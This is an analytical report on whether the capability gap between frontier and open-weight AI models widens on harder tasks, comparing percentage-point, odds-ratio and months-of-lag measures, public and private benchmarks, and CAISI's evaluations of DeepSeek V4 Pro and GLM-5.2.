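# Does the gap between frontier and trailing AI models widen on harder tasks?

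## What is compared, and three ways to measure a gap

The capability gap between frontier and trailing AI models is the difference between what the best models and the models behind them can do at the same date. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. In practice, it is a closed model from a leading US company, which lets customers use the model over the internet but does not let them download it. A trailing model is any less capable model, either because its developer has not caught up or because its developer wanted something small and cheap.

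People who track the gap usually summarize it as one figure, most often a number of months. That works if the gap is about the same on every kind of task, but it misleads if the gap is wider on harder tasks. In that case, a few developers remain the only ones with the hardest abilities, including some dangerous ones, for longer than the average implies, and a trailing model that seems nearly as good on everyday work can be far behind on a difficult problem or a long project. Whether the gap widens depends a good deal on how one measures it, so this section defines the measures first.

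### The models

Which closed model leads depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the top score as of 3 December 2026, with 368 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models from different dates. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own 206 professional tasks, which range from chip design to law, but rates it poor at software engineering. The other main contender is Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan and colleagues consider much improved but still overrated.

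A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Hardly any well-known release goes that far. None of the sixteen in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

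The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Lambert's timeline of key releases begins with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, but its 2026 entries all come from two Chinese companies, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. Chinese developers also made most of the best-liked open models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. On Raschka's scale, the top open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, and the top American one is Amazon's Ergo, with 323.

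Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The term describes how a model was made, so distilled models overlap with the other groups and have no single leader. For example, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B answered in Thai when users asked for Lao, so the cloud company Together AI trained it on Kimi K3.1 Pro's Lao translations. *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* reports that the student reached 93% of the teacher's score without losing its Thai. This result covers one narrow skill and doesn't show how the two models compare on others. Distillation is also a point of conflict between companies. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes it as a way of extracting capabilities from the company's models and as a safety risk.

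Leading companies also offer smaller models that are weaker by design. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, reports that a million tokens (fragments of words) of output cost $40 from Astra and $10 from Sol. Comparing the two is useful because they come from the same developer at the same date, so secrecy or a late start should explain less of any difference between them than of the difference between, say, Astra and Kimi.

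### Difficulty and length

A task can be "harder" in two senses. It is more difficult if a given solver is less likely to solve it, and it has a longer horizon if it would take a skilled person more time or has more steps that depend on one another. A competition math problem can be too difficult for nearly everyone but take a gifted student only twenty minutes. Upgrading a library in a large program can take an engineer a week even if no step is difficult. Long tasks are also hard because small chances of error compound over many steps, as the section on long software tasks shows.

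In most real tests, tasks that take experts longer also tend to contain harder steps, so a gap that grows with task length may be growing partly because of difficulty.

Researchers also need a way to estimate how hard each task is. They can ask human experts, who may misjudge what is hard for a machine, or infer difficulty from which models fail. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), for instance, treats language models like exam candidates and estimates each task's difficulty from their pattern of right and wrong answers. But if a researcher labels as "hard" whatever one trailing model failed, that model scores zero on the hard tasks by construction, and the gap there looks large whatever its true size. A fair estimate has to draw on many models, or on models other than the two being compared.

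### Points and odds

The simplest measure is the gap in percentage points, which is the frontier model's success rate minus the trailing model's. If the frontier model solves 80% of the tasks and the trailing model solves 60%, the gap is 20 points.

The second measure is the odds ratio, which is the frontier model's odds of success divided by the trailing model's. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the frontier model succeeds 80% of the time and the trailing model 60%, their odds are 4 and 1.5, so the odds ratio is about 2.7.

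Odds may look like a detour. They come from item response theory, a statistical method from exam research that takes a table of successes and failures and estimates an ability for each candidate and a difficulty for each question. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, uses a version of it to compare models, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its simplest form, which statisticians call the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability p that a model solves a task:

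p = 1 / (1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a model solves it half the time. The formula gives odds of e^(ability - difficulty). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(first ability - second ability). The odds ratio between two models is therefore the same at every difficulty.

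That is a strong assumption, because it means that one number sums up a model and one number sums up a task, that no model has a special talent for some tasks, and that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The benefit is a shared scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) explains that difficulties stay comparable, apart from a constant shift, whichever suitable group of models supplied the answers, and that more complicated formulas weaken this property. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026.

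### A tenfold gap, worked through

If a stronger model has an ability of 2.3 and a weaker one has an ability of 0, the stronger model has about ten times the weaker one's odds of success on every task, because e^2.3 is about 10.

| Difficulty of task | Stronger model solves | Weaker model solves | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2.3 | 99% | 90.8% | 8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 47.4% | 43 | 10 |
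| 1.15 | 76% | 24.0% | 52 | 10 |
| 2.3 | 50% | 9.1% | 41 | 10 |
| 4.5 | 10% | 1.1% | 9 | 10 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the gap in points rises from 8 to 52 and then falls to 9 because of the shape of the curve. Someone who ran only the three easier sets of tasks would report that the frontier model pulls away as tasks get harder, and someone who ran only the three harder sets would report that the models converge.

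The rise at the easy end causes the most trouble in practice, because old tests are at that end. The industry analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a benchmark "saturated" once all or most models have effectively solved it, and gives the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K as an example. If two models take a saturated test and then a fresh one, the gap in points between them will almost certainly grow, even if neither model is particularly weak on hard problems.

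Dividing the success rates works no better. The stronger model succeeds 1.1 times as often as the weaker one in the top row and nine times as often in the bottom row. This makes the gap appear to widen, although the distance between the two models never changes.

Measuring the gap in percentage points can also hide a real widening. Suppose the stronger model solves 90% of moderate tasks and 10% of very hard ones, while the weaker model solves 47% and 0.5%. From moderate to very hard tasks, the gap falls from 43 points to 9.5, but the odds ratio more than doubles, from about 10 to about 22.

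Real tasks may not follow the one-parameter formula. A common extension gives each task a second number, its discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates that a task with low discrimination has a flat curve, so even some strong models fail it. For the two invented models, a discrimination of 1 gives an odds ratio of 10, a discrimination of 2 gives 100, and a discrimination of one half gives about 3. The odds ratio therefore grows on harder tasks if those tasks also tend to have higher discrimination. A single ability score per model from the one-parameter formula cannot show whether this happens, because the formula treats the odds ratio as constant. Finding out requires the results at each level of difficulty.

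The odds ratio is noisy on very hard tasks. Suppose the frontier model solves ten of 100 such tasks and the trailing model solves one. The odds ratio is 11. If the trailing model solved one more, the ratio would drop to 5.4, and if it solved none, the ratio would be infinite. Tasks that both models nearly always fail, or nearly always solve, carry little information about the distance between them. Estimates of task difficulty are also imprecise. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a calibration on tens or hundreds of distinct models can be much less precise than one on the large samples of people who sit human exams. It also limits "ability" to performance within the tested domain, so a figure from mathematics may not apply to cyberattacks.

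Multiple-choice questions also distort the gap, because a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. On the hardest questions, both models' scores therefore drift towards 25% and the odds ratio towards 1.

### Months

The third unit is the lag, the time between the date when a closed model first reached a level and the date when a trailing model reached it. In Raschka's example, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score was level with that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model released in the meantime, the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day and drops whenever a stronger trailing model appears, so an average over several months is more informative than a figure for one date.

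On a plot of capability over time, the lag between closed and open-weight models is the horizontal distance between their lines, and the gap in index points is the vertical distance. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a widely used index of model capability, measures both. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier closed one when the closed one is not significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. A stricter rule, requiring the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, would add two months to the lag Epoch reported in May 2026.

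The lag that corresponds to a given odds ratio depends on how fast the frontier improves. If the frontier's odds on a given task triple every four months, the tenfold gap in the table puts the weaker model a little over eight months behind. If the odds triple every two months, the same gap is a lag of about four months.

The odds ratio and the lag can also give different results for harder tasks at a single date. Suppose a trailing model performs exactly like the frontier model of six months ago. Its lag is then six months on every task, even if the odds ratio is higher on hard tasks because they separate stronger from weaker models more sharply. A lag that grows with difficulty, unlike a rising odds ratio alone, means that the trailing model is weaker on hard tasks than the old frontier model whose average score it matches, as one might expect if its developer had copied the common skills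 and missed the rare ones.

Two biases affect lags in particular. First, dates come from public releases, and as Raschka notes, a laboratory may have reached a score earlier with a private model, which would make the true lag longer. Second, if a frontier model solved a task five months ago and no trailing model has solved it yet, the lag is at least five months. An average that leaves out such tasks covers only the ones on which trailing models have caught up, so it will tend to understate the lag on the hardest tasks.

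### Tests that models may have seen

None of the three units corrects for inflated scores. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or close copies of them in a model's training data, raises a score without a matching rise in ability. Developers can also tune a model towards a public test without training on its questions, which is a milder problem. The defence against both is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks are not public. One example is CAISI's PortBench, in which models must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. Some tests fall in between, such as the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

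Contamination matters for the comparison only when it helps one side more than the other. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models tend to score worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune harder for the public ones. That would make the gap look too small on public tests. It could also make the gap seem to widen with difficulty when it doesn't. Easy tests are mostly older, so their questions have had longer to leak. If trailing models have absorbed more of those questions, they will look close to the frontier on easy tests and far from it on new, hard ones, and leakage might explain the whole difference. The best protection is results on held-out tasks at several levels of difficulty, but few exist.

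In the cases that follow, the gap counts as widening on harder tasks only if the odds ratio or the lag grows with task difficulty or length. A larger gap in points is not enough, because that gap grows between easy and middling tasks even when the odds ratio between two models stays constant.

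## The average lag in months, on public and on private tests

Most published estimates put the best open-weight models two to six months behind the best closed ones, and most of those estimates rely on public tests. A comparison that separates public from private tests found a lag about twice as long on the private ones. One possible explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, in which case the longer figure is more accurate and the true lag may be the same at every level of difficulty. Another is that private tests are harder, which would be evidence that the gap widens on harder tasks.

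### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models from different years rarely take the same tests, because people lose interest in a test once every new model does well on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) still puts these models on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions and percentage scores in place of answers. The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is the discrimination from the previous section.

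Epoch estimates all these numbers together from a large table of benchmark scores, many of which are missing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model rates as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

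The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* fixes the scale at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. It also gives a rough conversion to the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and 5 points corresponded to one doubling of it when the index launched. By this conversion, a model with an 8-point lead can handle tasks about three times as long.

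Like any single score per model, the index averages over whatever tests people have run, so it cannot show whether open-weight models lag more on hard tests.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in index points was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in mid-2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

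In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The rise from three months in 2025 is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its method. The 2025 figure averages over capability levels, while the 2026 figure averages over the days from 1 January to 28 May.

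For each of those days, Epoch dated the best open-weight model by the significance rule from the previous section. It refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is lenient. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The rule could easily count Kimi K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro because their uncertainty ranges (148 to 159 and 151 to 161) overlap so much. This leniency is why the stricter rule adds two months to the lag.

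Epoch also warns that the index covers only models with enough public test results, which leaves out any that companies hold back.

### Other estimates of the average

Raschka measures the lag of individual releases instead of averaging over days. On the day their weights became public, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. These lags show no clear trend, and the oldest model, Llama 3.1, had the shortest. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one, so "open-weight models" is a mixed group.

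Others have found that the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the same kind of dating to the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis computes as a weighted average of scores on several tests. The lag falls from almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 came out, to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. In June, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through such data in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and found that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for that date on a related index.

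Dborin did not trust the line either, and repeated the exercise on 18 separate Artificial Analysis benchmarks. The average lag was just under five months and almost flat over the whole period. Both results can be true, because a model can match an old composite score by doing well enough in any area, and Dborin notes that much of the total improvement came in coding. Fast progress in coding can shorten the lag on the composite while the lag on most of the other tests stays the same.

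*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most optimistic account for open-weight models. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. Each era has its own benchmarks, with the best score set to 100. The paper measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

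That is a generous reading of three data points. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same agentic tests, and open models needed six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is well over half of 8.5 months. The first model of an era also stops being the frontier quite soon. According to the same analysis, the leading companies released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. The 8.5-month lag therefore covered about two closed releases and the 4.8-month lag nearly three, so open-weight models were not getting closer when the lag is counted in releases.

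Kimi K3's standing varies widely by measure. It beat Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite, trailed it by 3 points on the Intelligence Index, and was 95 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks, since developers can build training exercises that closely mimic a public test.

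### Why the gap in points looks small

Headlines often give the gap as a difference between two scores, which can look negligible. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported a gap of 6 points on the Intelligence Index at the end of April 2026, with GPT-5.5 at 60 and the best open-weight models at 54. Epoch measured an average lag of four months that spring.

One reason is that a benchmark distinguishes models well only near its own difficulty. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range with more noise. A composite averages over tests that are too easy for both models, tests that are too hard for both, and a few that separate them. In the previous section's example of a tenfold gap, a composite split evenly between the easiest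 and hardest tasks would show a difference of under 9 points.

The difference in points is also unstable. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis scored the best open-weight models at 44 and Claude Fable 5 at 60, a gap of 16 points. A month later, the release of Kimi K3, which it scored at 57, cut the gap to 3. Mozilla still found a 3-point gap on 1 September.

A lag in months is more robust than a gap in points because it depends mainly on the order of models, while a gap in points depends on the spacing between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale from benchmark results, then rebuilt it without the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed (agreement of 0.998), but the spacing changed enough to shift the estimated yearly change in quality-adjusted prices by 0.49 log points. A few swaps near the top of the ranking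 could still change a lag by months.

### Timing 17 benchmarks separately

A composite score mixes public and private tests, so comparing the lag on the two kinds requires measuring it on each test. The WeirdML team, which runs a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, did this around the middle of 2026 for nine public and eight private benchmarks.

For most benchmarks, the team set a threshold at every 5 percentage points, starting from 5%. For each threshold, they counted the months between the release of the first closed model to cross it and the release of the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of those gaps was 4.3 months. If the same two models produced the gap at several thresholds of one benchmark, the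 team counted it only once.

Few benchmarks include results for every important model, and a missing model can make the lag look too long or too short. The researchers therefore rejected a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it first and substantially changed the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements. The researchers then restored some datapoints it had rejected but removed none it had accepted. About 110 datapoints remained.

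Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In both groups the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has grown since. The two groups share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence for this trend. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models changed the results little for the period after July 2024.

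These lags are longer than Raschka's partly because the threshold method counts every level that a release newly clears, including old ones. Raschka instead compares a new model with the first closed model to reach its overall score. Suppose an open-weight model jumps past levels that closed models reached ten, eight and five months earlier. Its best level is five months behind, but its three datapoints average almost eight months. Kimi K2.5 produced a datapoint of about ten months on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in this way, although the model as a whole was not that far behind. Counting old levels inflates both the public and private figures, so it does not explain the difference between them.

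### Looking backward and looking forward

Each datapoint spans two dates, and its meaning depends on which one is used to date it. The forward-looking lag is dated to the closed model and measures how long others will take to match today's frontier. The backward-looking lag is dated to the open-weight model and measures the age of the frontier that open models have just matched. The 17-benchmark comparison uses the backward-looking lag because the forward-looking lag is not yet known for current models.

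Suppose a closed model reaches three new levels in January. Open-weight models match the easiest in April and the middle one in July, but still haven't matched the hardest by September. In May, the forward-looking average for January is three months, because only one gap has closed. In September, it is four and a half months. The average keeps rising as slower gaps close, so recent months always show a shorter lag than they will later. The backward-looking series records three months for April and six months for July, and neither number changes afterwards, so it is safe to use for comparing 2026 with 2024.

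The drawback is the bias that the previous section described. The hardest level does not appear in the series until an open-weight model reaches it. This does no harm when asking whether the lag at catch-up has grown over time, but it matters a great deal when asking whether the gap widens on harder tasks.

A backward-looking average leaves out gaps that are still open, as happened with WeirdML, a benchmark that asks models to write code for strange machine-learning problems that need a careful look at the data. An analysis of 19 tasks from summer 2025 found that open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024, o1-preview moved the frontier up. DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the gap four months later, and its May 2025 update and models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu followed, but eleven months after o1-preview no open-weight model had caught up. This gap was already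 longer than most of those in the 2026 averages, yet a backward-looking average for that summer would have excluded it.

The same DeepSeek update closed the reasoning gap in 8.5 months on the SemiAnalysis composite. The composite for that era included well-known public tests such as the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The model was still behind on problems that few developers would have practised for.

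### How much the doubling depends on the data

Several weaknesses in the 17-benchmark comparison make the private lag look longer than it is. The least familiar one involves hosting. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to the company that made the model, so they often test open-weight models from China through another company that hosts the model and promises to keep no data. WeirdML, METR and FrontierMath all rely on such hosts. These hosts sometimes introduce subtle faults that make the model perform worse, and comparing several hosts catches only some of the faults. But the faults could explain the whole difference between public and private tests only if they set open-weight models back by about four months of progress, on most of the private tests, without anyone noticing.

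Random error in the scores also affects the lag. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored slightly above its true ability, and a group with more models has more chances of this. If every score has a random error of about 3 points, and ten closed models and three open-weight ones are equally good, the highest-scoring closed model will typically score about 2 points above the highest-scoring open-weight one. With thresholds 5 points apart, that is enough to change some of the crossing dates. Benchmarks usually test more closed models, so the error tends to lengthen the measured lag.

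Some private tests may also have been less private for closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies may have seen questions from the two ARC-AGI sets when testers ran them through the companies' servers. Any benefit from this exposure would make closed models cross thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have.

Self-reported scores are a problem for public tests. The WeirdML team audited its sources and found that six of the 17 benchmarks had one independent evaluator running every model in the same way. Seven fell partly short of this standard. The other four (GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench), all public, relied heavily on scores that developers or others had submitted under varying conditions. Developers choose settings that flatter their models, so these scores are less reliable for both frontier and trailing models.

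Of the six clean benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME are public, while WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons are private. Comparing only those six would be the best check on the doubling, but it would be very noisy, with about six datapoints per benchmark spread over some three years. The eight private benchmarks also come from only six families, because FrontierMath and its hardest tier count as two benchmarks, as do ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2.

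The weaknesses could make the estimated lag either too long or too short. The team speculates, with little data, that developers prepare even for private benchmarks by training models on tasks that are easy to check automatically, and that the lag in real work is longer still. On balance, a longer lag on private tests seems well supported, but whether it is twice as long seems less certain.

### Is a private test a harder test?

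In the 17-benchmark comparison, the private benchmarks also tend to be harder. They include research-level mathematics and METR's long software tasks, while the public ones include grade-school word problems and multiple-choice questions that every recent model answers well. When the team sorted the benchmarks by skill, "reasoning" had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the longer lag could reflect privacy, difficulty or both.

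The overlap is weaker than the lists suggest, however. A benchmark yields a datapoint only when an open-weight model reaches a new level on it, so a saturated test such as GSM8K probably adds nothing to the figures for 2026. The current public lag must therefore come from public tests that still had room for improvement. Comparing low and high thresholds within one benchmark would be a more direct check, since it would hold privacy constant. But models reach the high thresholds later, so a lag that grows with time would look like one that grows with difficulty.

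In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond from its index and gave more weight to held-out tests, to prevent gaming. In October it released version 5, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the total. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. It would have been 26 points without Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were a week away from release.

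Results on the individual tests do not support attributing the jump to the tests being private. The table gives the best closed-model score and the best reported open-weight score on four of them.

| Test | Questions | Closed | Open-weight | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | private | 46% | 28% | 18 | 2.2 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | private | 72% | 45% | 27 | 3.1 |
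| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | outside the private share | 63% | 34% | 29 | 3.3 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | outside the private share | 68% | 37% | 31 | 3.6 |

The last two tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, must be public. Four tests that Artificial Analysis describes as private already carry 55% of the weight, which leaves only 5% of the private 60%, and one of these two carries 15% and the other 10%. Yet they have the widest gaps, in points and in odds. On another public test, the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model with 67%. New public tests may behave like private ones for a while, because developers have had little time to practise on them. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, and HLE-Diamond was a reworked version of an older test.

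Harder tests do not consistently show larger gaps either. FrontierCode 2.0 was the hardest of the four for the closed leader but has the smallest odds ratio. The CritPt subset is harder than the full test because Artificial Analysis removed the 30 questions that seven frontier models had solved in every attempt, but if anything that choice hurts frontier models more than trailing ones. The tests also measure different skills, so an open-weight developer's focus on coding would create a pattern unrelated to whether a test is private or how hard it is.

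Separating the effect of difficulty from the effect of keeping a test private requires private tests that differ only in difficulty. The US government's evaluations of Chinese models include some private tests, but they cover different subjects. FrontierMath comes closer, because its problems are private and sorted into tiers by difficulty.

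## One government test suite: DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs frontier and trailing models through the same mixture of public and non-public tests. Trailing models come close to the frontier on some tests and fall far behind on others, and the frontier model's score does not predict which tests those will be. In May 2026, CAISI put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to be level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

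### How CAISI tests a model

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the suite beforehand, so it could not drop a test after seeing the model do well on it.

CAISI also ran the model on cloud servers under its own control, with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. This avoids the subtle faults that outside hosts can introduce. To check the setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The result is reassuring, but this check would miss faults that appear only when a model uses tools over a long session.

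On tasks with many steps, every model used the same basic agent program and had the same budget. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking exercises, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), each token the model writes counts in full, each token of new input counts 23%, and every input token, new or repeated, adds another 2%. Repeated input counts so little because an agent rereads its history at each step. A model that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 new ones, with 10 million input tokens in total counting the rereading, uses 346,000 weighted tokens. Equal budgets stop one model from winning by working longer. They also ignore price, so a cheaper model gets no credit for the extra attempts it could make for the same money.

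CAISI then fitted the one-parameter formula from the first section to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It weighted domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine, so it counted for more than any one of the three mathematics tests. The fit put GPT-5.5 at 1260 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. DeepSeek's score was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

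### Why the developer's estimate was two months

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older. CAISI's scores partly match this. V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests (FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests), 1 point behind on GPQA-Diamond and 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified. It trailed by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, 16 on PortBench and 14 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, three tests that DeepSeek's report did not include.

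The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tests to count. Someone who wants a model for short science and mathematics questions could reasonably accept DeepSeek's estimate. The three tests that DeepSeek left out matter more for whether the gap widens on harder tasks, because a test on which Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro both score above 90% cannot show much of a difference.

### Equal scores for GPT-5.5, unequal gaps

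The table compares GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the May evaluation, with V4 Pro on the six tests outside mathematics. The odds ratios are calculated from CAISI's rounded scores.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | science questions with short answers | 79% | 74% | 5 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported bugs in open-source software | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.5 |
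| GPQA-Diamond | multiple-choice science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 |
| PortBench (non-public) | rewriting a tool in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 34 | about 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking exercises | 71% | 32% | 39 | 5.2 |

The mathematics tests provide little information about the gap, because both models scored at least 96% on all three. GPT-5.5 solved all 30 problems of a mock AIME, so its odds are infinite. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and a perfect score on 30 problems establishes only the first.

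GPT-5.5 scored 79% on FrontierScience, 79% on ARC-AGI-2 and 78% on PortBench, so the three tests are about equally difficult for the frontier model. V4 Pro came within 5 points on FrontierScience but fell 33 points short on ARC-AGI-2 and 34 on PortBench. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard errors that CAISI published in July imply a 95% range for the odds ratio of roughly 0.9 to 2.2 on FrontierScience and 2.7 to 7.7 on PortBench. The result on GPQA-Diamond is much less certain. Its odds ratio falls from 2.7 to 2.3 with July's unrounded scores, and its range overlaps with those of FrontierScience and PortBench.

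Two of the large ratios need a caveat. PortBench scores a model by the percentage of hidden test cases that its rewritten tool passes, so a partly working tool earns partial credit. A model that passes 78% of the cases for every tool gets the same score as one that rewrites 78% of the tools perfectly and fails every case on the rest, but the first never produces a fully working tool. The odds ratio on PortBench therefore compares shares of test cases passed, and the ratio for fully working tools could be larger or smaller.

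CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 exercises in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used its statistical model to estimate the results on the rest. That model assumes a constant odds ratio, so the 32% figure cannot show whether V4 Pro falls further behind on the hardest exercises.

### Why some tests show a larger gap

Neither secrecy nor task length fully explains the pattern. PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 are closed to the public, but CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and has the largest ratio. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond both require many steps, but so does SWE-bench Verified, which has a small gap, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles rather than long tasks. Developers have had plenty of time to practise on SWE-bench Verified, so its small gap might come from tuning, but CAISI's results cannot confirm that.

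V4 Pro scores 44% on PortBench and 74% on FrontierScience, but these scores don't show that PortBench is harder. Judging difficulty by the trailing model's own score is the circular reasoning described in the first section.

A test's odds ratio also depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. CAISI's fitted abilities imply that GPT-5.5 has about twelve times V4 Pro's odds on any given task, yet no ratio in the table is above 5.2. Much of this difference comes from averaging over tasks of varying difficulty. In the first section's example of a tenfold gap, a test split evenly between the easiest and hardest tasks would show an odds ratio of only 1.4, while a test made up entirely of medium-difficulty tasks would show the full tenfold gap.

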